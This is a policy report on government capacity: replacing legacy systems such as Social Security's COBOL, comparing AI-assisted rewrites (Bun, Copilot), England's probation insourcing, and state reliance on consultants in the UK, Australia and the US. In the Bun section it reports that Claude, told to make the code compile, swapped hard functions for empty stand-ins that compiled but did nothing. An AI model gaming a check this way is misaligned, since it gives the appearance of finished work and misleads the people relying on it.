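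The Social Security Administration (SSA) Office of the Inspector General's audit, *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024), found that seven years after the first plan, the agency had no approved strategy for replacing its legacy systems and no adequate process for identifying and tracking them. For some of the projects the auditors sampled, the agency had not kept records of costs or checked whether they had achieved the expected savings. It agreed with all eight recommendations.

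Six months later the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk, was planning to move the agency off COBOL within months, apparently by translating the code with AI. A technologist at the agency warned of "invisible errors and omissions", according to WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*. A crash would be obvious at once, but if the new system left a few thousand people off the payment list, the agency might not find out until they complained, and some of them might not realise they were owed anything.

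In April 2025, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee asked the inspector general's office to investigate whether the plan could disrupt payments to more than 70 million people. By then the agency had a slower version, an AI-assisted upgrade that Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (2025) put at three years and about $1 billion.

The agency has since improved its service. Callers to its national phone line waited 5.6 minutes on average in the year to September 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History* (2026). The agency also ended 29 hours of weekly downtime on its website. But an agency can improve its phone line and website without replacing the programs that calculate payments, and Social Security does not seem to have announced replacing them.

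### How quickly governments are replacing old systems

In 2019 GAO reviewed 65 federal legacy systems and identified the ten that most needed replacing. By July 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's report on GAO's follow-up audit. The other seven were between 23 and 59 years old and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run. At that rate, agencies would need another 14 years to replace them.

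Projects to replace old systems are risky too. GAO reviewed 16 critical IT purchases, most of them meant to replace or modernise legacy systems, and found many at high risk of security threats, technical problems or going over budget.

Legacy technology is also a problem in the UK. The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025). Government Transformation's *Government's digital deficit revealed*, which summarises the review, reports that legacy technology makes up 28% of public sector IT and that 22% of systems are rated "red", meaning they have a high risk of failure. A later study by the think tank Re:State found that nearly a quarter of the 319 central government systems assessed were rated red, according to TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated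 technology*.

These figures cover much more than COBOL, since a 15-year-old system can count as legacy if its supplier no longer supports it. They also depend on public bodies knowing what systems they have, and about 15% cannot give an accurate picture of their own legacy technology, according to City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*. The same article reports that half of central government's IT spending goes on maintaining old systems, and that 28% of the high-risk ones have no funding for repairs. Spending on maintenance leaves less money to replace these systems.

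### Two large rewrites in 2026

Programmers have long advised against rewriting a large program from scratch, because it takes years, and in the meantime each change to the old version has to be put off or made in both versions. In 2026 AI made some rewrites far cheaper. The best-documented example is the rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used the AI model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

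*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in AI use. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result looking good, but he gives an unusually full account of what went wrong.

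He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's existing patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others looked for errors. These reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, so they were less likely to accept its justifications for mistakes.

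One failure came after Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile, which means getting the computer to accept it as valid Rust. Claude replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so the program would have compiled but not worked. Sumner corrected the instructions and told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long justifications.

Tests could catch this sort of thing. Bun had about 60,000 of them, which made more than a million checks on what the program did. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, also sees this as central to the rewrite. Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed every test on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

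The rewrite still introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. In one case, Claude used a temporary figure for a size limit and never replaced it. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more than that. In another case, a line of code both checked a value and added a file to a list. Rust removes such checks from the finished product, so the file was no longer added, although the version developers use for testing still added it.

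GitHub, which hosts software projects, used a more gradual method for the program behind its coding assistant, Copilot. AI agents translated it into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub (2026), who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before AI agents. He put the cost at around $120,000 in AI use, plus three weeks of his own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

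The team replaced one component at a time and released 135 versions along the way, so it never had to switch everything over at once. It divided the changes into 128 batches, with automated tests and human review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). But no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026), so the company relied heavily on its tests.

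### What a benefit system lacks

For both teams, the old program served as a precise specification because it already did what they wanted the new one to do. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewriting well suited to AI agents, but that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. In an old benefit system, that includes how it handles the former miners with code 99.

Tests help only with what they cover. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used AI to translate a coding agent from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and improved the translation by measuring it on public benchmarks. A program one sixteenth as long can score well on benchmarks even if it has dropped functions they don't need. Such a loss may not matter much in a coding tool, but a benefits agency has a legal duty to the people who depend on its rarest rules.

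Governments do have one big advantage because their old systems have processed millions of real cases. An agency can run last year's claims through the old and new programs and compare every payment. It can also have AI invent unusual claims to look for differences that last year's cases would not show. This would give many agencies better tests than they have ever had, and cheap AI makes investigating thousands of mismatches much more practical. The comparison is harder, but still possible, where the result depends on the order of the overnight batch or on data from other agencies.

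Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. The table sets the two rewrites beside Social Security's task.

| | Bun | Copilot | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 535,496 before translation | Over 800,000 after translation | Over 60 million |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks | 3 years (2025 estimate) |
| Cost | $165,000 for AI | $120,000 for AI | About $1 billion (2025 estimate) |
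| Who knew the old program | Its creator and his team | The team that maintained it | Unclear for some parts |

At Bun's price per line, AI could translate 60 million lines for roughly $18 million, less than 2% of the $1 billion estimated in 2025. This is only a rough guide because the languages differ, but even at five times that price, translation would be about 9% of the estimate. Either the estimate is now far too high, or most of the money was for other work, such as testing, moving data and running two systems at once.

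### What governments have tried so far

Governments have published little evidence on using AI to replace COBOL. The US Air Force has worked with contractors to convert code in COBOL and another old language, IDEAL, into a working Java application, using a platform that combines several AI models. Jude Stanley, a technology chief on the project, says in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI* that the first Java version was often incoherent, and credits the progress to newer reasoning models and the people working with them. One of those models was o3 Mini, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so incoherent code is probably a smaller problem now.

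No government seems to have published an account of AI replacing a major tax or benefit system that then ran successfully for a full year. The speed of the Bun rewrite makes such a replacement look like a matter of time, but it may take longer than that speed suggests. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering researcher van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a target of a million lines per engineer per month. He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines within months, and fears that boards will postpone work on their legacy systems while they wait for that to happen.

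Sumner has since beaten Microsoft's target, at a pace of almost 1.5 million lines a month. So van Deursen was too pessimistic about speed, at least for a well-tested program whose creator is in charge. Van Deursen's worry about waiting is still reasonable, because the people who know the old systems will keep retiring.

IBM's *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) makes a related objection, that translating code is very different from modernising the platform it runs on. IBM sells the mainframe computers that run much of the world's COBOL, so it benefits if customers believe this. Still, an agency that translates its programs does also have to replace the schedule of overnight jobs, the databases and the links to other agencies.

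### Recovering the code and recovering the understanding

Sumner wanted the new version of Bun to resemble the old one closely, so that anyone who understood the Zig code would understand the Rust. This worked because his team understood the Zig code. If nobody at an agency understands its COBOL, nobody there will understand a faithful Java translation either. The translation would still help, because Java programmers are easier to hire and modern tools would make the program easier to change, but the new programmers would have the same questions about district 99.

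The missing information is often outside the code. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, an essay on using AI agents in old software, Osmani (2026) notes that such a system depends on knowledge and on other teams' expectations that appear nowhere in the program. AI can help recover some of this. It could read all 60 million lines, which no person could do, and list every rule that has no obvious basis in current law. If the agency still had its old files, AI might also find the 1987 ruling. If the files were gone, AI could suggest a plausible reason for the exception, but the agency could not know whether it was true.

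A public agency has to justify its decisions. A claimant can ask why a payment stopped, and a court can ask which law allowed it. Saying that the old system did the same is a poor answer, because the old system may have been wrong. The Medicaid software, for example, tested households instead of individuals. A perfect translation would have reproduced that error and passed any test that compared the new program with the old one.

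To correct such errors, somebody has to compare the program with the law and decide what to do about the people it has overpaid or underpaid. AI can do much of the comparison, but the decision may involve a repayment, an appeal or a change in the law, so it needs an official who has the authority to make it and knows enough to judge the AI's findings. Experienced staff are most useful at this stage because they can explain why a strange rule exists. An agency that lets them go because AI has made the code easy to translate may spend years working out what its new system does, even if the translation takes only months.

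## What happened when whole services came back to the state?

Probation depends much more on staff judgement than payroll and tax systems do, since those consist largely of software and rules. Probation staff supervise people serving sentences in the community or recently released from prison, and must assess how dangerous each of them is. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice handed most of this work to companies in 2015 and took it back in June 2021. More than 7,000 of the companies' staff joined the public service, so the ministry kept far more experienced people than the Canadian government did when it moved its pay work. But in 2024–25 the probation service met only seven of its 27 performance targets, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025).

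### Splitting the service

Before the reform, 35 self-governing public probation trusts ran the service. The ministry replaced them with a public National Probation Service for high-risk offenders and 21 Community Rehabilitation Companies for everyone else. In February 2015, eight mainly private suppliers took over the companies on contracts due to run until 2021–22. The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) reports that the ministry expected the reform to bring society £10.4 billion in net benefits by reducing reoffending.

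The ministry expected to pay the companies up to £3.7 billion. About £2.8 billion was fees for specified activities, such as running unpaid work. The other £0.9 billion was payment by results, which a company would earn if fewer of its offenders committed new crimes. The ministry left the companies free to choose their methods because it wanted them to innovate. But reoffending also depends on housing, jobs and drug treatment, which the companies did not control. The reoffending figures also took two years to arrive. The ministry could have learned some of this from pilots, but it cancelled those planned in the community and ended two in prisons early.

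### Why the companies lost money

By mid-2017 the companies' paid work was between 16% and 48% below forecast, while the ministry had modelled a fall of only 2%. The number of offenders under supervision had risen, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into changes to Community Rehabilitation Company contracts*, but the companies had fewer of the activities that earned fees. Courts made 15% fewer community orders in 2017 than in 2015, and attached fewer of the rehabilitation programmes that the ministry paid for separately. Courts could instead impose a new requirement that let the company choose the activity but brought no separate fee.

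The split probably reduced the companies' income too. Only the National Probation Service could advise courts on sentences, and it knew little about what the companies offered. The National Audit Office attributed the decline in community sentences partly to judges' and magistrates' low confidence in the companies.

The ministry had also misunderstood the companies' costs. It assumed 20% were fixed, meaning they would stay the same however much work there was. The companies later reported an average of 77%. Suppose a company expects to break even on income of £100 million a year, and its income falls by 30%. If 20% of its costs are fixed, it can save £24 million and loses £6 million. If 77% are fixed, it can save only about £7 million and loses £23 million.

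Payment by results added to the losses. The ministry measured reoffending against a 2011 baseline. A smaller proportion of offenders were reoffending than in 2011, but those who did committed 22% more offences each. The ministry later concluded that the baseline unfairly penalised the companies for trends that began before they took over. It expected them to owe £146 million in penalties if the contracts ran their full course. The companies forecast a total profit of £269 million when they bid, but by March 2018 they forecast a loss of £294 million.

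### From losses to poor supervision

Companies that were losing money had little reason to invest in the service, and the contracts allowed them to cut it. The ministry had only loosely specified some of the riskiest work, including how often staff should see offenders. Inspectors found that staff were not seeing many offenders in person, and that staff who relied on phone calls missed signs that an offender was becoming more dangerous. Hart and colleagues' model of cost-cutting by contractors predicts this kind of damage.

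The National Probation Service did better than the companies. In ten of 13 areas, inspectors judged its work to protect the public and reduce reoffending positively, while they judged the companies' work negatively in nine. The comparison is imperfect because the public service supervised different offenders, but the gap is large.

The ministry was also slow to use the penalties it had. In the first two years of the contracts for which figures are available, it imposed £7.7 million in penalties for poor performance but collected only £2.2 million, letting the companies reinvest or keep the rest. Stricter enforcement might have improved some services, but it would have increased losses at companies that the ministry could not easily replace.

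### The cost of leaving early

In July 2018 the ministry announced that it would end the contracts in December 2020, 14 months early. It feared that several companies would otherwise become insolvent at the same time. Three became insolvent anyway in February 2019, when their owner, Working Links, went into administration. The ministry had considered running their services through a government company, but it transferred the work to another contractor the next day.

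The early exit cost at least £171 million more than the original contracts required:

| What the ministry agreed | Cost |
|---|---|
| Lower penalties for reoffending | £114.8m |
| Better help for people leaving prison | £43.0m |
| Technical changes to payments | £13.2m |
| **Total** | **£171.0m** |

About a quarter of this paid for extra services. Most of the rest was money the companies would have owed the ministry, so it was a concession rather than a conventional exit fee. The ministry had also spent or committed £296 million on earlier attempts to keep the companies afloat, bringing the additional cost to £467 million. Even so, it expected to pay them £822 million less by December 2020 than it had first forecast, because they were doing less paid work.

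None of these figures is the cost of bringing probation in-house, because the ministry still planned to hire new contractors when it made the agreement. The estimate also left out payments to subcontractors and possible legal claims, and the companies continued for six months past the agreed end date.

In May 2019 the ministry changed its plan and decided to bring the supervision of offenders back in-house. In June 2020 it added the remaining services. Sasse and colleagues report that the justice secretary, Robert Buckland, said the pandemic required more "flexibility, control and resilience". They recommend at least two years of planning before a service returns. The ministry had about two years for supervision and one for the rest, most of it during the pandemic.

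### What the state received

In June 2021 the companies and the National Probation Service became a single Probation Service under HM Prison & Probation Service (HMPPS), an agency of the ministry. HMPPS still buys some help for offenders, such as advice on housing, mainly from charities and other voluntary organisations. It has hired many more people since then, but it is still short of qualified probation officers, who are the only staff allowed to supervise high-risk offenders. The National Audit Office gives these figures:

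| Measure | Around the return | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, full-time equivalent | 17,777 (June 2021) | 21,396 (March 2025) |
| Probation officer posts vacant | 14% (September 2021) | 21% (March 2025) |
| Officers with four years' service or less | 28% (March 2021) | 38% (March 2025) |
| High-risk share of community cases | 12% (June 2021) | 22% (December 2024) |
| Sick days per employee per year | 8.9 (March 2021) | 13.2 (March 2025) |
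| Performance targets met | 8 of 16 (2021–22) | 7 of 27 (2024–25) |

The total caseload hardly changed, at about 242,000 in March 2025, but the work became harder. High-risk cases in the community rose by 88% between June 2021 and December 2024, while the number of probation officers rose by only about a quarter, even counting those who qualified by March 2025.

In 2024 inspectors found that staff had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of cases, down from 60% across the companies and the National Probation Service in 2018–19. The inspectorate had changed its methods and the areas it sampled, so the true fall may be smaller. But in its own audits in 2023–24, HMPPS gave its worst rating to 38% of the plans it checked for managing offenders' risks.

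More recent inspection results were no better. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) covers 19 local probation units, of which 11 "require improvement" and eight are "inadequate". The inspectorate then paused its normal programme to concentrate on public protection. By the end of March 2026 it had reported on six regions. The two it had inspected before had improved, but not enough to meet its standard.

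The reoffending rate also rose, from 31% among people who began supervision in spring 2021 to 36% among those who began in summer 2023. The pandemic had pushed the earlier figure unusually low, so the rise is weaker evidence about the effect of the return than it seems.

### How much of the trouble came from outsourcing?

Jo Farrar, the ministry's most senior official, told MPs in December 2025 that the ministry "did inherit a problem" of staff shortages and high turnover, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The shortage lasted because a probation officer can take 27 months to qualify, so most of those who qualified in the first two years after the return had to start training before it. The National Audit Office assumes that the National Probation Service took on about 450 trainees in 2019–20. After the return, HMPPS initially aimed to take on 1,500 a year.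 The earlier reforms had also driven away experienced staff, whom new trainees could not quickly replace.

The public half, the National Probation Service, was also short of staff. In 2020, 60% of its staff had more work than they were supposed to handle, according to PoliticsHome's *Stretched probation staff facing unreasonably high workloads, watchdog warns ministers*. The split had probably contributed, since the public half ended up with 41% of cases instead of the planned 36%. But the ministry ran this half itself and could have trained more officers, so private companies are only partly to blame for the shortage.

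HMPPS then made the shortage worse by underestimating how many staff it needed. It based its estimates on how long each task took, but nobody had updated those timings since 2008 or 2009, several years before outsourcing. Staff surveyed by HMPPS said a first risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours on average, while HMPPS thought six hours should be enough. Even with its own lower timings, HMPPS found in 2024 that supervising offenders required about 15,700 staff. It had planned for 10,300 and had about 8,300. HMPPS called the estimate indicative and commissioned an outside review, but an error of a few hundred posts would make little difference to the gap.

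HMPPS was also short of money. It set its 2023–24 staffing target at 95% of what it thought it needed because it could not afford more. It also cut its recruitment target that year to 500 trainees. Earlier, a £26 million cut to the merger budget had led it to scale back plans for new software, such as a tool for supervising offenders remotely. These decisions came after the return, so outsourcing cannot explain them, although a ministry that had run the whole service throughout might have noticed sooner that its timings were wrong.

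HMPPS suspended unpaid work and rehabilitation programmes in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the resulting backlog still affected some results in 2025. In 2024–25, 63% of offenders finished their unpaid work within a year, against a target of 75%. Around 17,000 sentences ended between April 2021 and March 2025 without the offender starting a required programme. The pandemic contributed to this, but so did staff shortages, because overloaded units could cancel programmes to concentrate on dangerous offenders.

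Prison overcrowding gave the Probation Service more work from late 2023. Over about eight months, the government released more than 13,325 prisoners early and gave the service no extra resources to supervise them. It began another early-release scheme in September 2024. The ministry would probably have needed such schemes whoever ran probation, because the prisons were running out of space. If companies had still held the contracts, the ministry would also have had to negotiate with them over the extra work.

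The effect of reorganising twice is harder to isolate. Staff told the National Audit Office that constant change left them little time to improve their work or learn from experienced colleagues. But in 2023–24, 84% of the roughly 100 proposed changes to national procedures were routine and unrelated to any major reform. The National Audit Office did not assess how HMPPS carried out the 2021 merger, so there is little direct evidence of how much harm the second reorganisation did. A union wants to move probation again, this time out of civil service control, according to Civil Service World's *Union calls for probation to be taken out of civil service control*.

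Outsourcing and the split therefore explain much of the service's poor condition in 2021, but less of its decline since then. The later decline probably has more to do with the rise in high-risk cases, the early releases and HMPPS's failure to work out how many staff it needed. Staying with the companies would probably not have preserved the results of 2018–19 either, because they were losing money and had begun to plan further cuts.

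### A pension contract in trouble

The British government now faces a similar choice over Capita, the company that administers the civil service pension scheme. In July 2026 a minister described the contract as a "prime candidate" for insourcing, according to Computer Weekly's *Capita civil service pension contract ‘prime candidate’ for insourcing, says government minister* (2026). By then the government was using its own resources to support Capita, and the minister said the government would make Capita pay for them.

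Payment would only partly make up for such help, because officials who support a contractor cannot do their usual work for their departments. But if those officials process pension cases themselves, the government will have some people who know the work before it takes over. It will need them, because Capita's staff may start looking for other jobs if they expect the contract to end. Capita would also have less reason to invest in the service. After the Ministry of Justice agreed to end the probation contracts early, the rehabilitation companies began sending it plans to withdraw services.

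The minister's description was not a decision to insource. The Cabinet Office announced its Insourcing Unit two months later, but pensions would be much harder for the unit to start with than cleaning, because a cleaner can learn a new building in days, while a pension administrator has to work out what someone is owed from a career that may have lasted 40 years.

### Legal control and the ability to run a service

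Taking probation back did give the ministry more freedom to change it. Since April 2024, staff have generally stopped seeing offenders during the last third of their time on licence, the period of supervision after prison. A year later, HMPPS began ending supervision after 16 weeks for some lower-risk offenders. The ministry could make both changes without renegotiating 21 contracts. In 2017, it had to change the contracts and promise the companies more money to stabilise them.

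So far, HMPPS has used much of this freedom to do less. In an average month of 2024–25, 46 of its 108 local units did not provide all the required supervision. Cutting contact with lower-risk offenders is sensible if it gives officers more time for dangerous ones, and officers saw the highest-risk group 15% to 20% more often after the first change. But HMPPS has not yet evaluated the longer-term effect on public safety.

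To run the service well, HMPPS also has to know what the work involves. The ministry misjudged the companies' fixed costs when it outsourced probation, and HMPPS later misjudged how many staff it would need when the service came back. Neither had a reliable account of how long the work took or what it cost. HMPPS now has better data on how long tasks take. According to the Probation Institute's *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service*, the latest figures still leave it expecting to be at least 3,150 people short of the 15,000 it needs for supervision, even if recruitment goes to plan, and it aims to close the gap by March 2027. It hopes that simpler procedures and new software, including an AI tool that transcribes and summarises meetings with offenders, will free up the equivalent of about 1,700 staff, which is fewer than it originally expected.

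More staff would not be enough either, as HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National inspection* (2025) points out. Between 2022 and early 2024, probation officers in Wales had the lowest average workload of any region, at 104% of capacity, yet inspectors later found the same weaknesses in public protection there as elsewhere. The two regions that improved on reinspection were the East of England, which had been among the most overloaded, and Kent, Surrey and Sussex, where 31% of officer posts were vacant in March 2025. The inspectorate credits the better results to managers who gave public protection more attention. Managers can do that before the staff shortage ends, but they still need experienced officers to check assessments and teach new recruits, and this year's trainees will take years to gain that experience.

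## Can a government recover analysis and advice it has bought from consultants?

A government that buys advice usually has less to check than one that buys probation services. Inspectors can read a sample of probation cases and judge whether officers missed signs of danger. But if a government asks a consultancy whether to merge two hospitals, it gets a report whose conclusions depend on the consultants' judgement.

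Suppose consultants tell a department it could save £8 million a year by closing its local offices, which cost £10 million to run and receive a million visits. They assume that 80% of visitors will switch to the website and that the rest will phone, at £10 a call. If only 40% switch, the calls will cost £6 million and the saving will fall to £4 million. An official who has made such estimates before will probably question the 80%, but one who hasn't may check the arithmetic, find it correct and approve the plan.

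Residents notice when a contractor fails to empty the bins, and employees notice when a payroll system pays them the wrong amount. But the department will learn how many visitors switch only if it closes the offices, after it has paid for the report. Officials learn to spot weak assumptions mainly by making their own forecasts and seeing how they turn out, so if they stop doing analysis, they also get worse at judging the analysis they buy.

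### Do consultants weaken the state?

The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that each time a department hires consultants for a task, it becomes more likely to need them again, because its own staff miss the practice. They also object that the same firms advise governments and the companies that governments regulate. They would still let governments hire consultants, but want contracts to require that officials learn from the work. Their evidence is mostly case studies, which can establish that departments become dependent on consultants in this way, but not how often.

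Some of the best numerical evidence comes from English hospitals. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, covers between 120 and 128 acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals, from 2009–10 to 2012–13. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants, and all but five trusts used them.

The researchers measured efficiency mainly with an NHS index of unit costs. A trust scores 100 if its treatments cost the national average and 110 if they cost 10% more. They estimated how the score varied with spending on consultants, allowing for each trust's score the year before, its size, its spare beds, local costs and several other differences.

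Trusts that spent more on consultants were slightly less efficient. Each extra £100,000 was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the index. Using a second measure, based on total spending per bed, the researchers estimated the extra cost at about £880. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the average trust spent about £325 million a year and 0.1% of that is around £325,000, hundreds of times more than £880. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

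Even the direction of the result doesn't fit the industry's own claim. The Management Consultancies Association, which represents British firms, has claimed that clients get back an average of £6 for every £1 in fees. At that rate, £100,000 of advice would have saved the average trust nearly 0.2% of its costs, and its score should have fallen.

Hospitals that are already struggling may hire more consultants, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers allowed for each trust's earlier efficiency, and they found the same link when they used the previous year's consulting fees. They also found that inefficient trusts did not spend significantly more on consultants. But something else could still have caused both the consulting spending and the inefficiency, such as a merger that required outside advice and raised costs. The researchers take some comfort from their model explaining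 almost all the variation in the index, but this is weak reassurance because much of the model's accuracy probably comes from including the previous year's score.

The data also combine every kind of project, so some of the advice may have been worth the money. The study measured costs, but Mazzucato and Collington worry mainly about lost expertise, which may not affect costs for years.

A follow-up study, PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, comes closer to their argument. It reports that trusts' spending on consultants depended strongly on their past use of consultants, even when performance had not improved. This could mean that trusts had become dependent, but a trust that was always short of managers would also hire consultants year after year.

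### Why departments keep hiring them

Consultants can be cheaper than permanent staff for rare or temporary work. A department that needs a mergers specialist for six months would waste money employing one for 30 years. HMRC hired Bain & Co for a similar reason while it reorganised its IT. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the English health service has relatively few managers, so a trust may have nobody to spare for a large project.

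Clients are partly to blame for poor results. *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (Policy & Politics, 2018) criticises politicians and managers who buy badly and then fail to act even on good advice. The Canadian government's handling of Gartner's warning about Phoenix is a clear example.

Pay caps and hiring freezes may be a deeper cause. If a government limits its staff while their work keeps growing, departments will buy the labour they cannot recruit, and banning consultants would leave the work undone. Departments can also keep relying on consultants after the original shortage ends. According to *PACP* (2025), a briefing by the Canadian immigration department (IRCC) for a parliamentary committee, the department first used IT consultants to fill specialised gaps and handle surges in work, but came to rely on them more than it had expected.

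Both explanations can be true, because a hiring limit can start the dependence and lost practice can prolong it. If both are, lifting the limit will help but won't be enough to end the dependence.

### Australia's attempt to bring core work back

Australia is a useful test because its government expanded the public service and discouraged outsourcing at about the same time. The previous government had held staff numbers near their 2006–07 level for years, which encouraged agencies to hire contractors. After the change of government in 2022, the Department of Finance calculated for the first time what this cost across the public service.

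The count put the cost of the external workforce at A$20.8 billion in 2021–22, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). About A$6.5 billion went on external labour (consultants, contractors and temporary workers from labour-hire firms), and the other A$14.3 billion went to companies that ran whole services. The Department of Defence accounted for 76% of the total, so most of the money was not spent on policy advice.

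A scandal at the consultancy PwC added to the political pressure in 2023. A partner in its Australian firm had advised the Treasury on rules against tax avoidance by multinationals and shared confidential plans with colleagues, who used them to seek business from companies the rules would affect. PwC later sold its government consulting business for A$1. The scandal was an example of the conflict of interest that Mazzucato and Collington describe, though it had little to do with lost expertise.

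In October 2023 the Australian government announced that its own employees should do its "core work". The Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) administers the policy, and its *APS Strategic Commissioning Framework* cites the loss of skills as one reason for it. Agencies may not outsource writing cabinet submissions, drafting laws or leading policy work. They should also take back tasks such as cost-benefit analysis and contract management, according to ANAO's *Implementation of the APS Strategic Commissioning Framework*. Each agency otherwise decides what its core work is, and from 2024–25 most set themselves targets for spending less on suppliers to do it.

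The government also set up its own consultancy, Australian Government Consulting, in late 2023. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* recommends the same approach for English hospitals because it keeps skills within the service. Public Sector Network's *The APS of 2027 is being built right now* reports that the Australian unit has completed over 40 projects for 16 agencies and that its clients rate it better than private consultants 80% of the time. These ratings measure client satisfaction, though, and a client who cannot judge a private firm's analysis will find the unit's just as hard to judge.

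### What Australia achieved

According to the APSC's *2025 Public Update Implementation of the APS Strategic Commissioning Framework* (2025), agencies reported cutting their spending on outsourced core work by A$542.3 million in 2024–25, slightly more than their combined target of A$527.6 million. But the APSC did not check what agencies told it. More than half of the reduction came from the Department of Defence, which reported a cut of A$308 million, exactly its target, and could not break the figure down by type of work. Of the 75 agencies with targets, 27 achieved 60% or less of their target, and their most common explanation was that they could not recruit.

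Only a small part of the reported reduction came from analysis. Outside Defence, agencies cut A$5.7 million of outsourced policy work and A$24.4 million of data and research, together about 13% of the A$234 million in cuts they reported. They cut A$73 million from IT. The number of agencies that outsourced some of their core policy work fell from 28 to 18, which is the best sign that some of this work has returned in-house.

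ANAO judged the policy only "partly effective". Its main criticism was that an agency could meet its target while spending more on external labour overall. For example, an agency could replace five contractors who wrote policy papers, count the reduction, and then hire ten contractors for work it did not define as core. Twelve of the 22 public bodies ANAO examined had increased their spending on external labour in 2024–25.

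| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Public service employees | 159,179 (June 2022) | 198,529 (June 2025) |
| Cost of external labour | A$6.5bn (2021–22) | A$6.0bn (2023–24) |
| Agencies outsourcing some core policy work | 28 of 80 (2024–25) | 18 of 83 (2025–26) |
| Agencies with a reduction target | 75 (2024–25) | 40 (2025–26) |
| Temporary personnel contracts | A$2.33bn (2024–25) | A$3.53bn (2025–26) |

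Spending on external labour fell by about 8% before the first targets took effect, so the targets cannot explain that fall. The increase in staff may have contributed. But the public service grew by a quarter in three years, and if contractors had mainly been filling in for missing employees, spending on them should probably have fallen further. Many of the new employees must have been doing new or neglected work.

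The last row of the table is more worrying. It comes from a Canberra Times article that the CPSU, a public service union, republished as *Union slams 'letting agencies off the hook' as labour hire contracts soar*. *APS consulting spend has surged despite push to bring more work*, an article on opposition senator Paterson's website, reports that the total had stayed between A$2.2 billion and A$2.4 billion a year since 2021–22. The jump to A$3.53 billion may overstate the change, because a contract signed in one year can cover work in later years. The jump is also weak evidence that agencies are buying more policy advice, because IT labour was a large part of it.

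The government has given no complete count of the posts it converted. Agencies linked 1,646 external positions to their 2024–25 targets and 226 to their 2025–26 targets, but many gave no number. The figures are also for planned replacements, so they do not show how many employees now do the work.

The savings are uncertain too. In 2024 the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that the government had saved A$4 billion by spending less on consultants, contractors and labour hire, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *APS set to bring more than half a billion dollars of core*. The APSC does not count reductions under its targets as savings, because agencies then have to pay their own staff to do the work. For example, replacing a consultant who costs A$300,000 a year with an employee who costs A$200,000 saves the government only A$100,000.

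The government dropped the targets for 2026–27. By then 62 of 105 agencies said they outsourced little or no core work, and the APSC considered targets less effective for making further progress. The ANAO agreed that the targets had been a poor measure, but wanted agencies to remain accountable for reducing their reliance on outside workers. The APSC's evaluation of the first year had not examined whether that reliance had fallen or whether agencies' own staff had become more capable. Australia has probably recovered some analytical work, but nobody has measured whether its officials have become better analysts.

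### Ending contracts at Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security ended contracts much faster in 2025, under presidential orders to cut spending and remove diversity programmes. It was not trying to bring the work in-house. It fully or partly terminated 438 contracts between 20 January and 30 September, according to GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* (September 2026). The department said it could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs, but GAO concluded that this saving "will not fully materialize".

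The $10.5 billion was the most the department could have spent. Nearly $10 billion of it came from 30 IT contracts that let the department place orders up to a maximum value over ten years but required it to buy very little. Cancelling such contracts saves only what the department would otherwise have spent, which could be much less than the maximum.

The department also still needed the IT. In fiscal year 2025 it committed over $1.7 billion to meeting the same needs through government-wide contracts. At that rate the total would reach $10 billion in about six years, so any saving depends on whether the new contracts are cheaper. GAO had found a similar problem the month before. Its *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reported that some of the savings DOGE claimed from contracts, grants and leases across government were wrong or unsupported.

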